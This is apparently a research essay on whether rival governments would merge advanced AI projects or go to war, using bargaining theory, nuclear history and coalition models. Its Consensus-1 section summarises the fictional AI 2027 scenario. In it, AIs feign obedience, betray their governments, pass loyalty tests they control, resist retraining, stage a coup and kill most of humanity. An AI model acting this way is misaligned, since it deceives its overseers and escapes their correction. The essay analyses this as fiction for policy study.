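Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that confers military strength, so each concession invites another. In this model neither side ever fights, not even the one making the concessions, provided that a small concession always changes the odds of winning a war by a small amount. War becomes possible when a single concession changes the odds a great deal, as when one side gives up a mountain pass. Governments merging AGI projects should therefore exchange chips, staff and access in small batches. The hardest step to divide would be access to a system that could improve itself, since whoever had it first might be far ahead within weeks.

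*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests two other ways to make promises credible. Better lie detection might show whether leaders mean to keep a treaty, but it would not show what their successors will want, or what the same leaders will want when they are stronger. A country could also build an AGI that refuses to help that country disempower other nations. That AGI would not always follow its owner's instructions, and its owner could retrain it unless foreigners guarded the computers.

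### Consensus-1

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious solution, an AI called Consensus-1 that enforces a treaty between the United States and China against both countries. Consensus-1 appears in both of the scenario's endings.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has an obedient superintelligence named Safer-4, while DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, has one that only pretends to obey. By the end of 2027 the American project has five times the computing power of the Chinese one. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers war to get it. Diplomats discuss a joint project and an international inspectorate, but neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither trusts the technology for checking the other's honesty, so they do nothing.

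In July 2028 the two AIs negotiate a treaty. They design Consensus-1 together and make enforcing the treaty its overriding purpose, ahead of any later order or attempt at retraining. They also design chips that can run nothing else. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so neither would gain by backing out halfway. They do not have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war at home.

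This is a clever solution to Powell's problem. The exchange proceeds in small steps, and by the end neither government can profit from its future strength by breaking the treaty. But the treaty only appears to establish joint rule, and it leads to American hegemony. China's own AI has secretly told Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and will betray the country for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while Beijing hears only about a fair peace. Around 2030 the AIs orchestrate a bloodless coup in China, and other countries then join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

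The race ending is worse. Neither country's AI is loyal to anyone, and in 2029 the two AIs offer their governments Consensus-1, which they describe as a neutral successor with the goal of helping both nations flourish. Its actual goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

A government can trust Consensus-1 only as far as it trusts whoever inspected the design, and the story itself gives good reasons to doubt such inspections. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats warn China that its AI is probably disloyal and offer a set of tests. The Chinese run the tests in their own data centres, where the AI may have been in charge of security for some time, and it passes. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues consider whether American leaders could convince China by repeating the warning under a lie detector. They conclude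 that China would not trust a detector built by American AIs, and that China's own AIs might sabotage a Chinese one.

If both AGIs followed instructions, neither ending could happen as written, because China's AGI would search the design for traps on China's behalf. Washington could still order its AGI to hide a trap, and the Chinese system might miss it if the American one were much more capable. The two governments would therefore have to design the enforcer together while their AGIs were about equally capable. In the story they do it after the United States has pulled ahead, and the terms reflect that lead.

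Mistakes in the treaty would also be very hard to correct, because Consensus-1 would resist later orders. The governments could give themselves a joint right to amend the treaty, but they would then have to decide who spoke for each country, and a faction that seized power in Washington would take over America's vote.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to this: if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

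Stepping aside in this way would be closer to a voluntary surrender than a negotiated merger, because the charter guarantees OpenAI no share of the other project and leaves the details to agreements in each case. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a competitor is safety-conscious enough to deserve help. If three companies each had a better-than-even chance of building AGI soon, the charter would not settle which of them should stop.

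It is unclear whether the promise still holds. In October 2025, OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) so that the state would not oppose its restructuring. The agreement requires OpenAI's for-profit arm to publish the charter, described as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute, and neither party can end the agreement alone. But in April 2026, *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set out five principles that do not include the promise. Altman expects only periods when OpenAI has to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside.

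OpenAI still had the charter on its website in August. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring, called on OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to explain how it would carry it out. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards but also praised commercial competition for helping to prevent a concentration of power. A company with this view would not be eager to join the leading project.

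California might be able to go to court if OpenAI abandoned the charter, but the competitor expecting help is not a party to the agreement. A judge could also more easily order a company to publish a document than to lend its best researchers to a competitor. The promise was easy to make in 2018, when AGI seemed remote. OpenAI is now reportedly planning to sell shares to the public, and stopping its own work to help a competitor would cost its investors an enormous amount. Its commitment problem resembles that of a rising state, which can easily promise concessions before it becomes strong.

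### Mergers under threat

In a coerced merger, a threat produces the agreement, and the parties still negotiate their shares.

Governments can force a merger most easily on companies. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the American government powers over private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five largest competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The other companies' leaders could have fought in court or held out for huge payments, but they accept token sums because they also get places in the new project. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, the leader, OpenBrain, loses most of its computing power when the President sells it to the merged Elaris Labs, whose model looks more trustworthy. The state remains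 stronger than the companies after such a merger, so it can still enforce the terms. This makes each company's share reasonably safe from the other companies, but not from the state.

A threat can speed up a sale between states. Fearon notes that talk in the United States Senate of military action apparently made Napoleon keener to sell Louisiana. But a land sale is soon over, whereas partners in an AGI project would depend on each other's good behaviour for decades.

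In the worked example, the laggard's threat to attack is credible because attacking is worth 4 and waiting is worth at most 2.8. The leader should therefore agree to a binding share of around half, even though it expects to be far stronger later. Coercion can thus produce a fairer merger than goodwill would. But if only the threat holds the leader to the bargain, the bargain will end once the laggard can no longer carry it out. If the laggard expects to be able to sabotage the leader's data centres for only two more years, it has to use that time to secure something that will still protect it afterwards, such as physical control of half the computers. A cash payment or a seat on a committee would not be enough.

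A leader can also coerce a laggard, and here the weaker side has the commitment problem. A defeated government might hand over its data centres but secretly keep a copy of the weights. If the leader cannot check, it may decide to destroy the laggard's whole computing industry or occupy the country, even after the laggard has offered to surrender. Good verification would therefore protect the laggard as well as the leader.

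### When each route is likelier

Conquest must be fast, and it must be secret because a rival that sees the attack coming can strike first or disperse its computers. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project by 25% in late 2027 and by 40% two months later, but China still builds a superintelligence. A successful attack would have to do much more damage.

Protection from nuclear retaliation is probably the hardest requirement. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine better missile interceptors and a few thousand undersea drones that find and follow every enemy missile submarine. Few governments would risk their cities on such a system without testing it, but testing it or producing it in large numbers could reveal the plan. An attack on the AGI project alone might not provoke a nuclear response, unless the victim thought losing its AGI meant losing its independence.

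A merger requires domestic consent, and each side must trust that it will receive its promised share. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, and most Americans support negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees. In the bargaining model, refusing would be a mistake if China was about to attack, but a leader who doubts that the other side will fight sees no reason to share.

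Consent can also fail because signing a treaty may put politicians out of office. Powell models a government that fights for this reason. Suppose the party in power keeps 90% of whatever the country gains and the opposition gets 10%. The country has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize, so its rival would concede at most 60%. If the government has a 30% chance of staying in power after signing and a 60% chance after winning a war, the best possible treaty gives it about 20% of the prize on average, and war gives it about 23%. It fights, even though the country as a whole would do better with the treaty. An American president who gave Beijing half of the country's most valuable technology could easily be in this position.

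A merger is most likely when the lead is small and growing slowly, when both sides have nuclear arsenals that can survive an attack, and when each can see what the other is doing. Conquest becomes more likely if progress suddenly accelerates or if the laggard discovers late that it is far behind. A merger also requires both governments to believe that AGI will transform the balance of power. If the laggard does not believe this, it has no reason to attack, but it also has no reason to insist on a binding share, and it may realize its mistake only when its chances in a war are already falling.

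Governments might also fight to escape the cost of a standoff. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that keeping enough forces to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". In a letter Powell quotes, he told his secretary of state that the country might then have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment it could choose. A later president who had to keep a permanent watch on every large data centre in the world might be tempted to reason the same way. Eisenhower, however, thought deterrence would work, and he did not attack.

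## Past attempts to merge rivals or monopolise a weapon

Americans had debated Eisenhower's question several years before he raised it. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and Americans argued about what to do before the Soviet Union built its own. Some wanted to hand the technology to an international authority, which would have amounted to a negotiated merger. Others wanted to threaten Moscow with war or start one. The American government offered a merger on terms that Moscow refused, never came close to an attack, and lost its monopoly when the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

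### An authority that would own the atom

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to plan how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency in Tennessee. One of the five was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their plan is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

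Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first considered banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check, but soon gave up the idea. A plant that makes fuel for power stations does much the same work as one that makes material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what the owners intended. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, questioning staff of every rank, and the group doubted that capable people would want such a dreary job. Governments would also have a strong reason to cheat if they suspected their neighbours of cheating.

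They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate all the plants that could make bomb material, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries could keep the safer work, such as small research reactors. Cheating would be much easier to spot, because any uranium mine outside the Authority would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove that a legal mine was diverting ore.

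The Authority would have no army able to defend its plants. The consultants accepted that an aggressive government could seize those on its territory, so they wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". If one country seized its share, the others could seize theirs. Putting half of a joint AGI project's computers on the weaker partner's territory would follow the same reasoning.

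The Authority would first survey and take over raw materials, then production plants, and finally explosives research. The United States would release its knowledge in stages as this happened. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country one of the five years it would need to build a bomb. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, and the consultants assured American readers that their country would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway. They probably had to say this to get a hearing in Washington, but it did not reassure the Soviet government.

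The plan also relied on a technical mistake. The consultants thought the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel, making it very hard to turn into a bomb, and then safely supply it to national power stations. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that fuel cannot be denatured in this way. Even Oppenheimer, one of the consultants, misjudged which atomic activities were safe, so the designers of an AGI treaty could easily make the same kind of mistake about uses of a data centre.

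### Baruch's terms and Moscow's refusal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote it. His speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) kept the Authority but added swift punishment for violators, whom no great power could protect with its veto in the UN Security Council. Baruch argued that a government which seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for long debates. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system of control was working.

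Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium at the start, with nothing comparable from the American side. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, secrecy about its research and secrecy about its uranium. The United States was asking it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue with the plan.

The public argument was mostly about the veto, which Acheson and Wallace thought irrelevant. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it however the Security Council voted, and the vote would not make that war less dangerous. They were probably right militarily, but the Soviet Union was heavily outnumbered at the United Nations, and giving up the veto would have let an American-led majority declare a war against it lawful.

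Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all stocks within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would remain. This would have disarmed the United States first and left it with almost no way to check on anyone else. Stalin's cables, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that he agreed in November to add inspection bodies under the Security Council, after his foreign minister reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for ignoring control. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the proposals from taking effect.

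Moscow had good reasons to refuse. Inspectors would have found the plants that American bombers would need to hit, and Soviet advisers expected Americans to run the Authority in practice. But better terms might not have helped. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the negotiations would have failed for any of several reasons. Any order of steps would have favoured one side, and an inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed a mortal danger to Moscow. They think success would have required something like equal military power, or a Soviet Union content with second place.

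Stalin could also wait, because he expected the Soviet Union to catch up, and it did so within three years of the vote. A government that expects to have its own weapon soon has little reason to accept a minor share of someone else's. The failure of the Baruch Plan is therefore strong evidence against a merger between a leader and a rival that is catching up, but weaker evidence if the rival knows it will never catch up.

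### Threatening war while the monopoly lasted

In *The Atomic Bomb*, written less than two weeks after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) described three ways to avoid the destruction of civilisation. The best was a merger, in which an international authority would have the sole power to make atomic bombs, but he feared this was Utopian. Failing that, the United States could form a consortium of close allies that shared military secrets, and use its temporary superiority to disarm every country that would not join. This might require one or two short wars, and he doubted that Washington would be ruthless enough. The last hope was a hegemon, a single power that would win the next world war decisively enough to rule everyone else.

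Over the next three years Russell called repeatedly for the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Scholars disagree about whether to call this preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, argues that Russell wanted to use the threat to prevent a war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, calls it a conditional form of preventive war, and finds that until 1947 Russell publicly expected the Soviets to give in. By May 1948 he no longer thought they would yield without war, as he wrote in a private letter, but he still supported the threat.

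Russell later gave confusing accounts of this. In a 1959 BBC interview quoted by The Spectator (1996), he said it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war, and he did not repent of it. He also said that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." A threat avoids war only if the other side gives way, and Stalin had already turned down international control when he had no bomb.

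John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory, apparently wanted to bomb the Soviet Union without threatening it first. In an article published soon after his death in 1957, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Much of the evidence for his view is second-hand, but his wife and daughter both believed that he held it. He would have reasoned that if war is certain and the enemy is growing stronger, it is better to fight now. The argument is valid, but war was not certain, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly on a large scale.

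Several American generals and newspaper columnists also wanted a preventive war. The government did not, partly because its monopoly on the bomb was far from a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 at the end of 1948, and its planners did not know where many of the targets were. Soviet troops could have occupied much of Europe for a year or more, and the American public, after four years of war, wanted its soldiers home.

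Officials also thought they had plenty of time, although two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and many policymakers were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Support for preventive war grew noticeably only in 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. In August of that year the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, called publicly for a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech.

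The bargaining model implies that the United States had a motive to attack the Soviet Union. Some officials thought an unprovoked attack would be un-American, and this may have mattered a lot. But Zaidi and Dafoe judge that a strike would have become a realistic option if policymakers had been more alarmed about the Soviet programme and had known where its facilities were. A government with AGI might be that alarmed about a rival and know where the rival's facilities are. It might also have a less bloody way to attack than dropping atomic bombs on a country with the largest army in Europe.

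### Britain's dwindling asset

The monopoly was partly British. In 1941 British scientists led the world in planning a bomb, and when Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that October, the British government showed little enthusiasm. By July 1942 the Americans had moved ahead. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset", which it should trade for a partnership while it was still worth something. His warning came nearly too late, as the Americans stopped sharing most of what they knew in early 1943.

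Churchill got the partnership back at Quebec in August 1943. In a secret agreement, he and Roosevelt promised not to use the bomb against each other, not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent, and not to pass information to third parties unless both agreed. Britain let the American president decide what would be a fair division of any commercial benefits after the war. British scientists then joined the American project as junior partners. On paper, Britain had a veto over the use of the bomb, and in July 1945 its representatives formally consented to its use on Japan.

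In September 1944 the two leaders also agreed to continue full collaboration after the war until both decided to end it. Roosevelt died the next April, and American officials could not find their copy of this second agreement, which someone had apparently filed among naval papers. Congress did not know about either promise. In August 1946, a few months after the exposure of a Soviet spy ring that included a British physicist, Congress passed the McMahon Act. The act put atomic energy under a civilian commission and barred sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country.

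Britain could do little about it. The United States no longer needed British scientists, though it still wanted uranium from the Belgian Congo, over which Britain had some influence. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right to be consulted about the use of the bomb and let the Americans have more of the ore, in return for a limited exchange of information.

By then Britain was building its own bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had told colleagues in 1946 that they needed one with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it." Prime Minister Clement Attlee and a few ministers secretly approved the project in January 1947, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. Full cooperation with the United States resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite. It resumed largely because Britain had shown that it could build nuclear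 weapons without American help.

This is a discouraging precedent for an allied consortium. The two governments had just won a war together and trusted each other about as much as great powers ever do, yet the arrangement lasted only three years. However, the promises were unusually weak because two men had made them in secret. Congress would have been much less likely to override a Senate-approved treaty by accident. Britain also had no bombs or large plants of its own to keep when the Americans stopped cooperating.

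Britain built its own atomic bomb because the United States stopped sharing nuclear research with it, and had one six years later, although the United States had never threatened it. An ally that remembered this would want its own copy of the model weights from the start of an AGI consortium. The leading member might refuse, remembering that Klaus Fuchs, one of the British scientists in the wartime bomb project, passed its secrets to Moscow.

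### Two rivals against everyone else

France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union could have stopped China together, but they never both wanted to use force in the same year. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the Chinese programme, and Khrushchev was not interested. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, but by then the Americans were reluctant.

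The United States and the Soviet Union managed to cooperate on a treaty instead. As joint chairmen of a disarmament conference in Geneva, they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, with the article on inspections left blank until they agreed on it the following January. The hardest question had been West Germany's access to nuclear weapons. The United States had wanted its European allies to run a nuclear fleet jointly, but the Soviet Union feared that this would give West Germany control over nuclear weapons. The United States eventually gave up the fleet so that the two governments could agree on a treaty.

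The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons if they promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. All other members had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and would get help with peaceful nuclear technology. The superpowers pooled nothing, and the Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 10,000 warheads in 1968 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

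In 1963 Kennedy worried that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear powers. There were five in 1968, or six if one counts Israel, which had probably built a bomb without testing it. There are now nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped keep the number low, but so did American and Soviet protection, which made a bomb less necessary for many allies. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

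*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, gives one explanation of why this treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, so neither could hope to win by racing, and both would lose if more countries got the bomb. On this view, the United States and China will not reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. If that is right, a joint effort to keep out newcomers would come after a standoff between the two leaders and depend on that standoff continuing, so it would not be a step towards merging their AGIs.

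### States that merged by consent

Governments have sometimes given up their independence without being conquered. In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker argued that a federation is a bargain between politicians who want to expand their control but cannot or will not conquer, and politicians who accept a loss of independence because of a military threat or opportunity. He thought both motives were necessary but not sufficient. Critics have complained that a determined researcher can find a military threat behind almost any federation.

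Joseph Parent set a stricter test in *Uniting States* (2011). He treats voluntary union as an extreme form of alliance, which states choose only when they face a threat that is very intense, has no end in sight and endangers all of them about equally. An ordinary alliance is enough against a weaker threat, and if the threat falls mainly on one state, the others have no reason to give up so much sovereignty. Even when the threat is severe and shared, leaders have to persuade their publics to unite, usually with the help of a crisis. Parent's successful cases are the United States and Switzerland. The failed unions he studies are Gran Colombia, which fell apart in about a decade, and Sweden and Norway, which separated in 1905.

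The thirteen American states fit this account fairly well. In the 1780s Britain still held forts on American soil, Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American trade, and Congress could not levy taxes to pay for an army. The crisis came in 1786–87, when indebted farmers in Massachusetts took up arms. The constitution drafted in 1787 gave small states the same number of senators as large ones, and no state could lose this equality without its consent. It took effect once nine states had approved it, so no single state could block it, and the new government began work in 1789. Rhode Island did not join until May 1790, after the Senate had voted to cut off its trade.

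Even this union was not purely voluntary, and the states had advantages that AGI rivals would lack. They had recently fought on the same side, they already had a common congress, and none had an army that could conquer the rest. The bargain also left open whether a state could leave. The Civil War settled that question seventy years later and killed more than 600,000 people.

Egypt and Syria united much faster. In January 1958 a group of Syrian officers flew to Cairo and asked the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, for an immediate union. They feared a communist takeover and one another's plots, and Syria had just been through a crisis with Turkey and the United States. Nasser was reluctant but agreed on condition that Syria dissolve its political parties, keep its army out of politics and accept a centralised state, not a federation. The United Arab Republic was formed in February.

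Egypt had about six times as many people as Syria, and Egyptians soon held most of the power in the union. Nasser sent his closest military colleague to govern Syria, and in July 1961 he nationalised much of its business. Syrian officers seized Damascus on 28 September, flew Nasser's colleague to Cairo and declared Syria independent. Nasser sent paratroopers, then called off the operation. Syria had faced most of the threat that produced the union, and it had given up its independence without obtaining any guarantees. It could leave only because it still had an army on its own territory.

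Lasting unions of this kind are very rare. England and Scotland joined in 1707, and Tanganyika and Zanzibar formed Tanzania in 1964. The Swiss founded their federal state in 1848, but only after a short civil war. It would be hard to find two leading powers of their day that merged as equals. Britain offered France a complete union on 16 June 1940, when German troops were already in Paris. Marshal Pétain reportedly compared it to "fusion with a corpse", and the French government fell that evening. Extreme danger can evidently make a great power propose a merger, but by then its partner may have nothing left to contribute.

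These cases suggest that an allied consortium is more likely than a US–China merger. The United States and China meet Riker's first condition, since each would like to control the other's AGI and neither can safely conquer the other. But the states Parent studied united against an outsider, whereas the United States and China would mainly fear each other. Fear of weak newcomers might lead both to accept a treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but probably not a shared government. America's allies could unite with it against China, although Britain's experience suggests that they should get written guarantees, perhaps backed by controls built into the hardware.

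### Where AGI differs from the bomb

AGI is much easier to copy than a bomb. The Authority proposed in 1946 could have controlled atomic weapons by controlling uranium, and someone would have noticed if a stockpile was stolen, whereas a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place. Many proposals treat advanced chips as the new uranium, as Hatz notes, and controlling them would help. But the British needed almost six years to build a bomb from what their scientists remembered, while an ally expelled from an AGI project with a copy of the weights and enough chips could have a working AGI within days. This makes expulsion less useful to the leading member and gives it more reason never to share the weights.

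AGI would also be valuable in peacetime. In 1946 governments owned the whole atomic industry and nobody was making money from atomic power, so countries could have transferred the industry to an international authority without much economic loss. Most advanced AI, however, is built by companies, and their customers use it for a wide range of tasks. The consultants could separate dangerous facilities, such as enrichment plants, from safe uses, such as a hospital's supply of isotopes, but an AGI that designs drugs could also design weapons. An authority that owned every dangerous system would therefore own a large part of the world's economy. Intelsat, which pooled a profitable technology, may be a better guide to dividing the income. An AGI agreement would also need a different version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of peaceful technology, since the leaders could safely share the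 drugs but not the system that designed them.

With AGI, the balance of power may shift faster than it did after 1945, and towards the leader instead of its rivals. The American nuclear lead was bound to shrink, which gave Stalin time to refuse Baruch's offer and build his own bomb. If AGI can improve itself, the leader's advantage may grow every month, and a rival that refuses a poor offer may never get a better one. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear weapons add little to a country's security once it can retaliate after any attack, while nobody has identified a similar limit for AI. The nuclear limit helped the superpowers live with each other's arsenals while they worked together against newcomers. They signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty nineteen years after the first Soviet test, but governments with AGI might have to settle their differences before the next election.

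## Who would be let in, and whether they would stay

The United States dropped Britain from its atomic project once American scientists could manage without British help. Governments that pooled their AGIs would be tempted to drop a partner in the same way, and each would know it. Before joining, a government would want to know who else was joining and whether the others could later expel it.

### The smallest group that can win

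William Riker's size principle, from *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), is the classic account of who gets in. Riker argued that when the winners of a contest divide what the losers lose, and can pay one another for support, they will form a coalition just large enough to be sure of winning. Suppose five equally strong players each stake 1, and any three can take the stakes of the other two. Three winners share 2, so each gains two-thirds. Four winners share 1, so each gains a quarter. If all five join, there are no losers and nobody gains anything.

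Riker thought this also explained why alliances fall apart after a total victory, when the winners no longer have an enemy and so have more partners than they need. In January 1815, less than a year after Napoleon's first defeat, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France against their allies Russia and Prussia.

Players who are unsure how much support they need will recruit extra supporters. Governments would know little about the strength of one another's AGIs, so a coalition might start with more members than it needed and drop some as it learned more.

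Ruling groups are often larger or smaller than the principle predicts. Many parliamentary countries have had minority governments, and others have had coalitions that included parties they didn't need for a majority. Even dictators often share power more widely than they seem to need to. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites research on African autocracies which found that ruling coalitions were relatively large and represented ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size.

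Unlike a party left out of a government, which has to wait for the next election, a state left out of an AGI coalition could build its own AGI. Suppose an outsider has a 20% chance of doing so, and the members would lose half of what they have if it succeeded. They would then lose a tenth on average by leaving it out, so they should be willing to offer it up to that share to join, unless they would lose less by stopping it through sabotage or by withholding chips. On this reasoning France might be worth a share, but Bolivia would not. The Netherlands would have a different claim, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that are needed to produce the most advanced chips and that nobody else can yet replace.

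The benefits of AGI are also easier to share than the spoils of a war. A new cancer drug is worth no less to Americans if Indonesians can have it too. Control is harder to share, because one government can gain votes only if others lose them. A coalition might therefore share drugs and income generously but keep the votes for its existing members, and a government offered membership should check whether it would get votes or only benefits.

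Members might even turn away a useful newcomer because they feared how it would vote. Egorov and Sonin describe a ruler who would gain by sharing some power with the middle class, but refuses because the middle class would then use that power to take the rest. For example, suppose an AGI coalition's founders get 5 a year alone. If they admit a newcomer, they get 6 in the first year but only 2 a year after that, because the newcomer votes to change the rules. Over ten years, they get 24 if they admit it and 50 if they refuse. So they refuse, although both sides would gain if the newcomer could make a binding promise to leave the rules alone. The founders could offer it an income without a vote, but the newcomer would have to trust them to keep paying.

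### Who would be expelled next

Riker's winners should also consider which of them would be expelled next. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models this risk. A group of players can expel everyone else if it holds more than a set fraction of the total power, such as half. Expelled players never return, and promises are not binding. The remaining players divide the benefits in proportion to their power. Each player therefore wants its partners to have as little power as possible, provided that it will not be expelled in a later round.

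A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup is both strong enough to expel the others and stable afterwards. One can find such coalitions by starting with the smallest groups and working upwards. A single player is always stable, but under majority rule a pair with unequal power is not, because the stronger member has more than half of the pair's power and can expel the weaker.

Suppose three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so expelling someone takes more than 6, which requires at least two players. The players with 3 and 4 could expel the one with 5, but the player with 4 would then expel the one with 3, who therefore refuses to take part. The weaker partner in each of the other pairs has the same reason to refuse, so all three stay.

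If a fourth player with a power of 10 joins them, the total rises to 22 and a majority requires more than 11. The newcomer is twice as strong as anyone else but cannot win alone. The other three have 12 between them and already know they are safe with one another, so they expel it. None of them would accept a partnership with the newcomer, because it would expel its partner next.

A government with the best AGI could be in this position if its lead was large enough to frighten the others but too small for it to defeat them together. If its power grew from 10 to 13, it would have more than half of the new total of 25 and could expel all three. The three would have to act while it was still growing, for the same reason that the laggard attacks early in Powell's model.

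Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a similar problem for trading blocs. In its example, 100 people each control an equal share of the economy. If larger economies grow faster, 51 people could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 far behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc.

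The 2008 model predicts that members would start a purge even if they feared being expelled next, but that a larger group would carry it out, so fewer would be expelled. Egorov and Sonin note that when members are almost equal in power and a majority can expel the rest, groups of 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 or 63 are stable. In a coalition of 100, a group of 51 would not risk a purge, because 31 of its members could then safely expel the other 20. A group of 63 could expel the other 37, because 31 is just short of a majority of 63. Similarly, if nine countries had nearly equal AGIs, seven would expel two.

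### When only two are left

If two members have 60% and 40% of their combined power, a majority threshold lets the stronger expel the weaker at once. The same is true at 50.1% and 49.9%, so only an exactly equal pair would be safe. This is unrealistic for states, since a government with slightly more than half of the combined military power could not remove the other without an extremely destructive war.

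A higher threshold is a simple way to represent how hard conquest is. If expelling a partner takes more than 70% of the combined power, the member with 60% cannot expel the other, and both stay. They would remain together only until the stronger one's share passed 70%.

Unequal growth could carry the stronger member over that line. Suppose its power starts at 60 and doubles every year, while the weaker member's starts at 40 and grows by 60% a year. After two years they would have 240 and about 102, giving the stronger member just over 70% of their combined power. If they grew by 5% and 3% a year instead, this would take 23 years.

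The stronger member might pull ahead even if both had equally good technology. Forethought argues that growth may keep accelerating after AGI, because countries can turn output into more AI and robots, which produce more output. In its simplest formula, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ reaches *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*) after time *t*, where *k* is the same constant for every country. Its growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy of 60 at first grows one and a half times as fast as an economy of 40. When the larger economy reaches 160, the smaller is at only about 69, so the larger has 70% of the total. It would pass the threshold before it tripled in size, without breaking any agreement.

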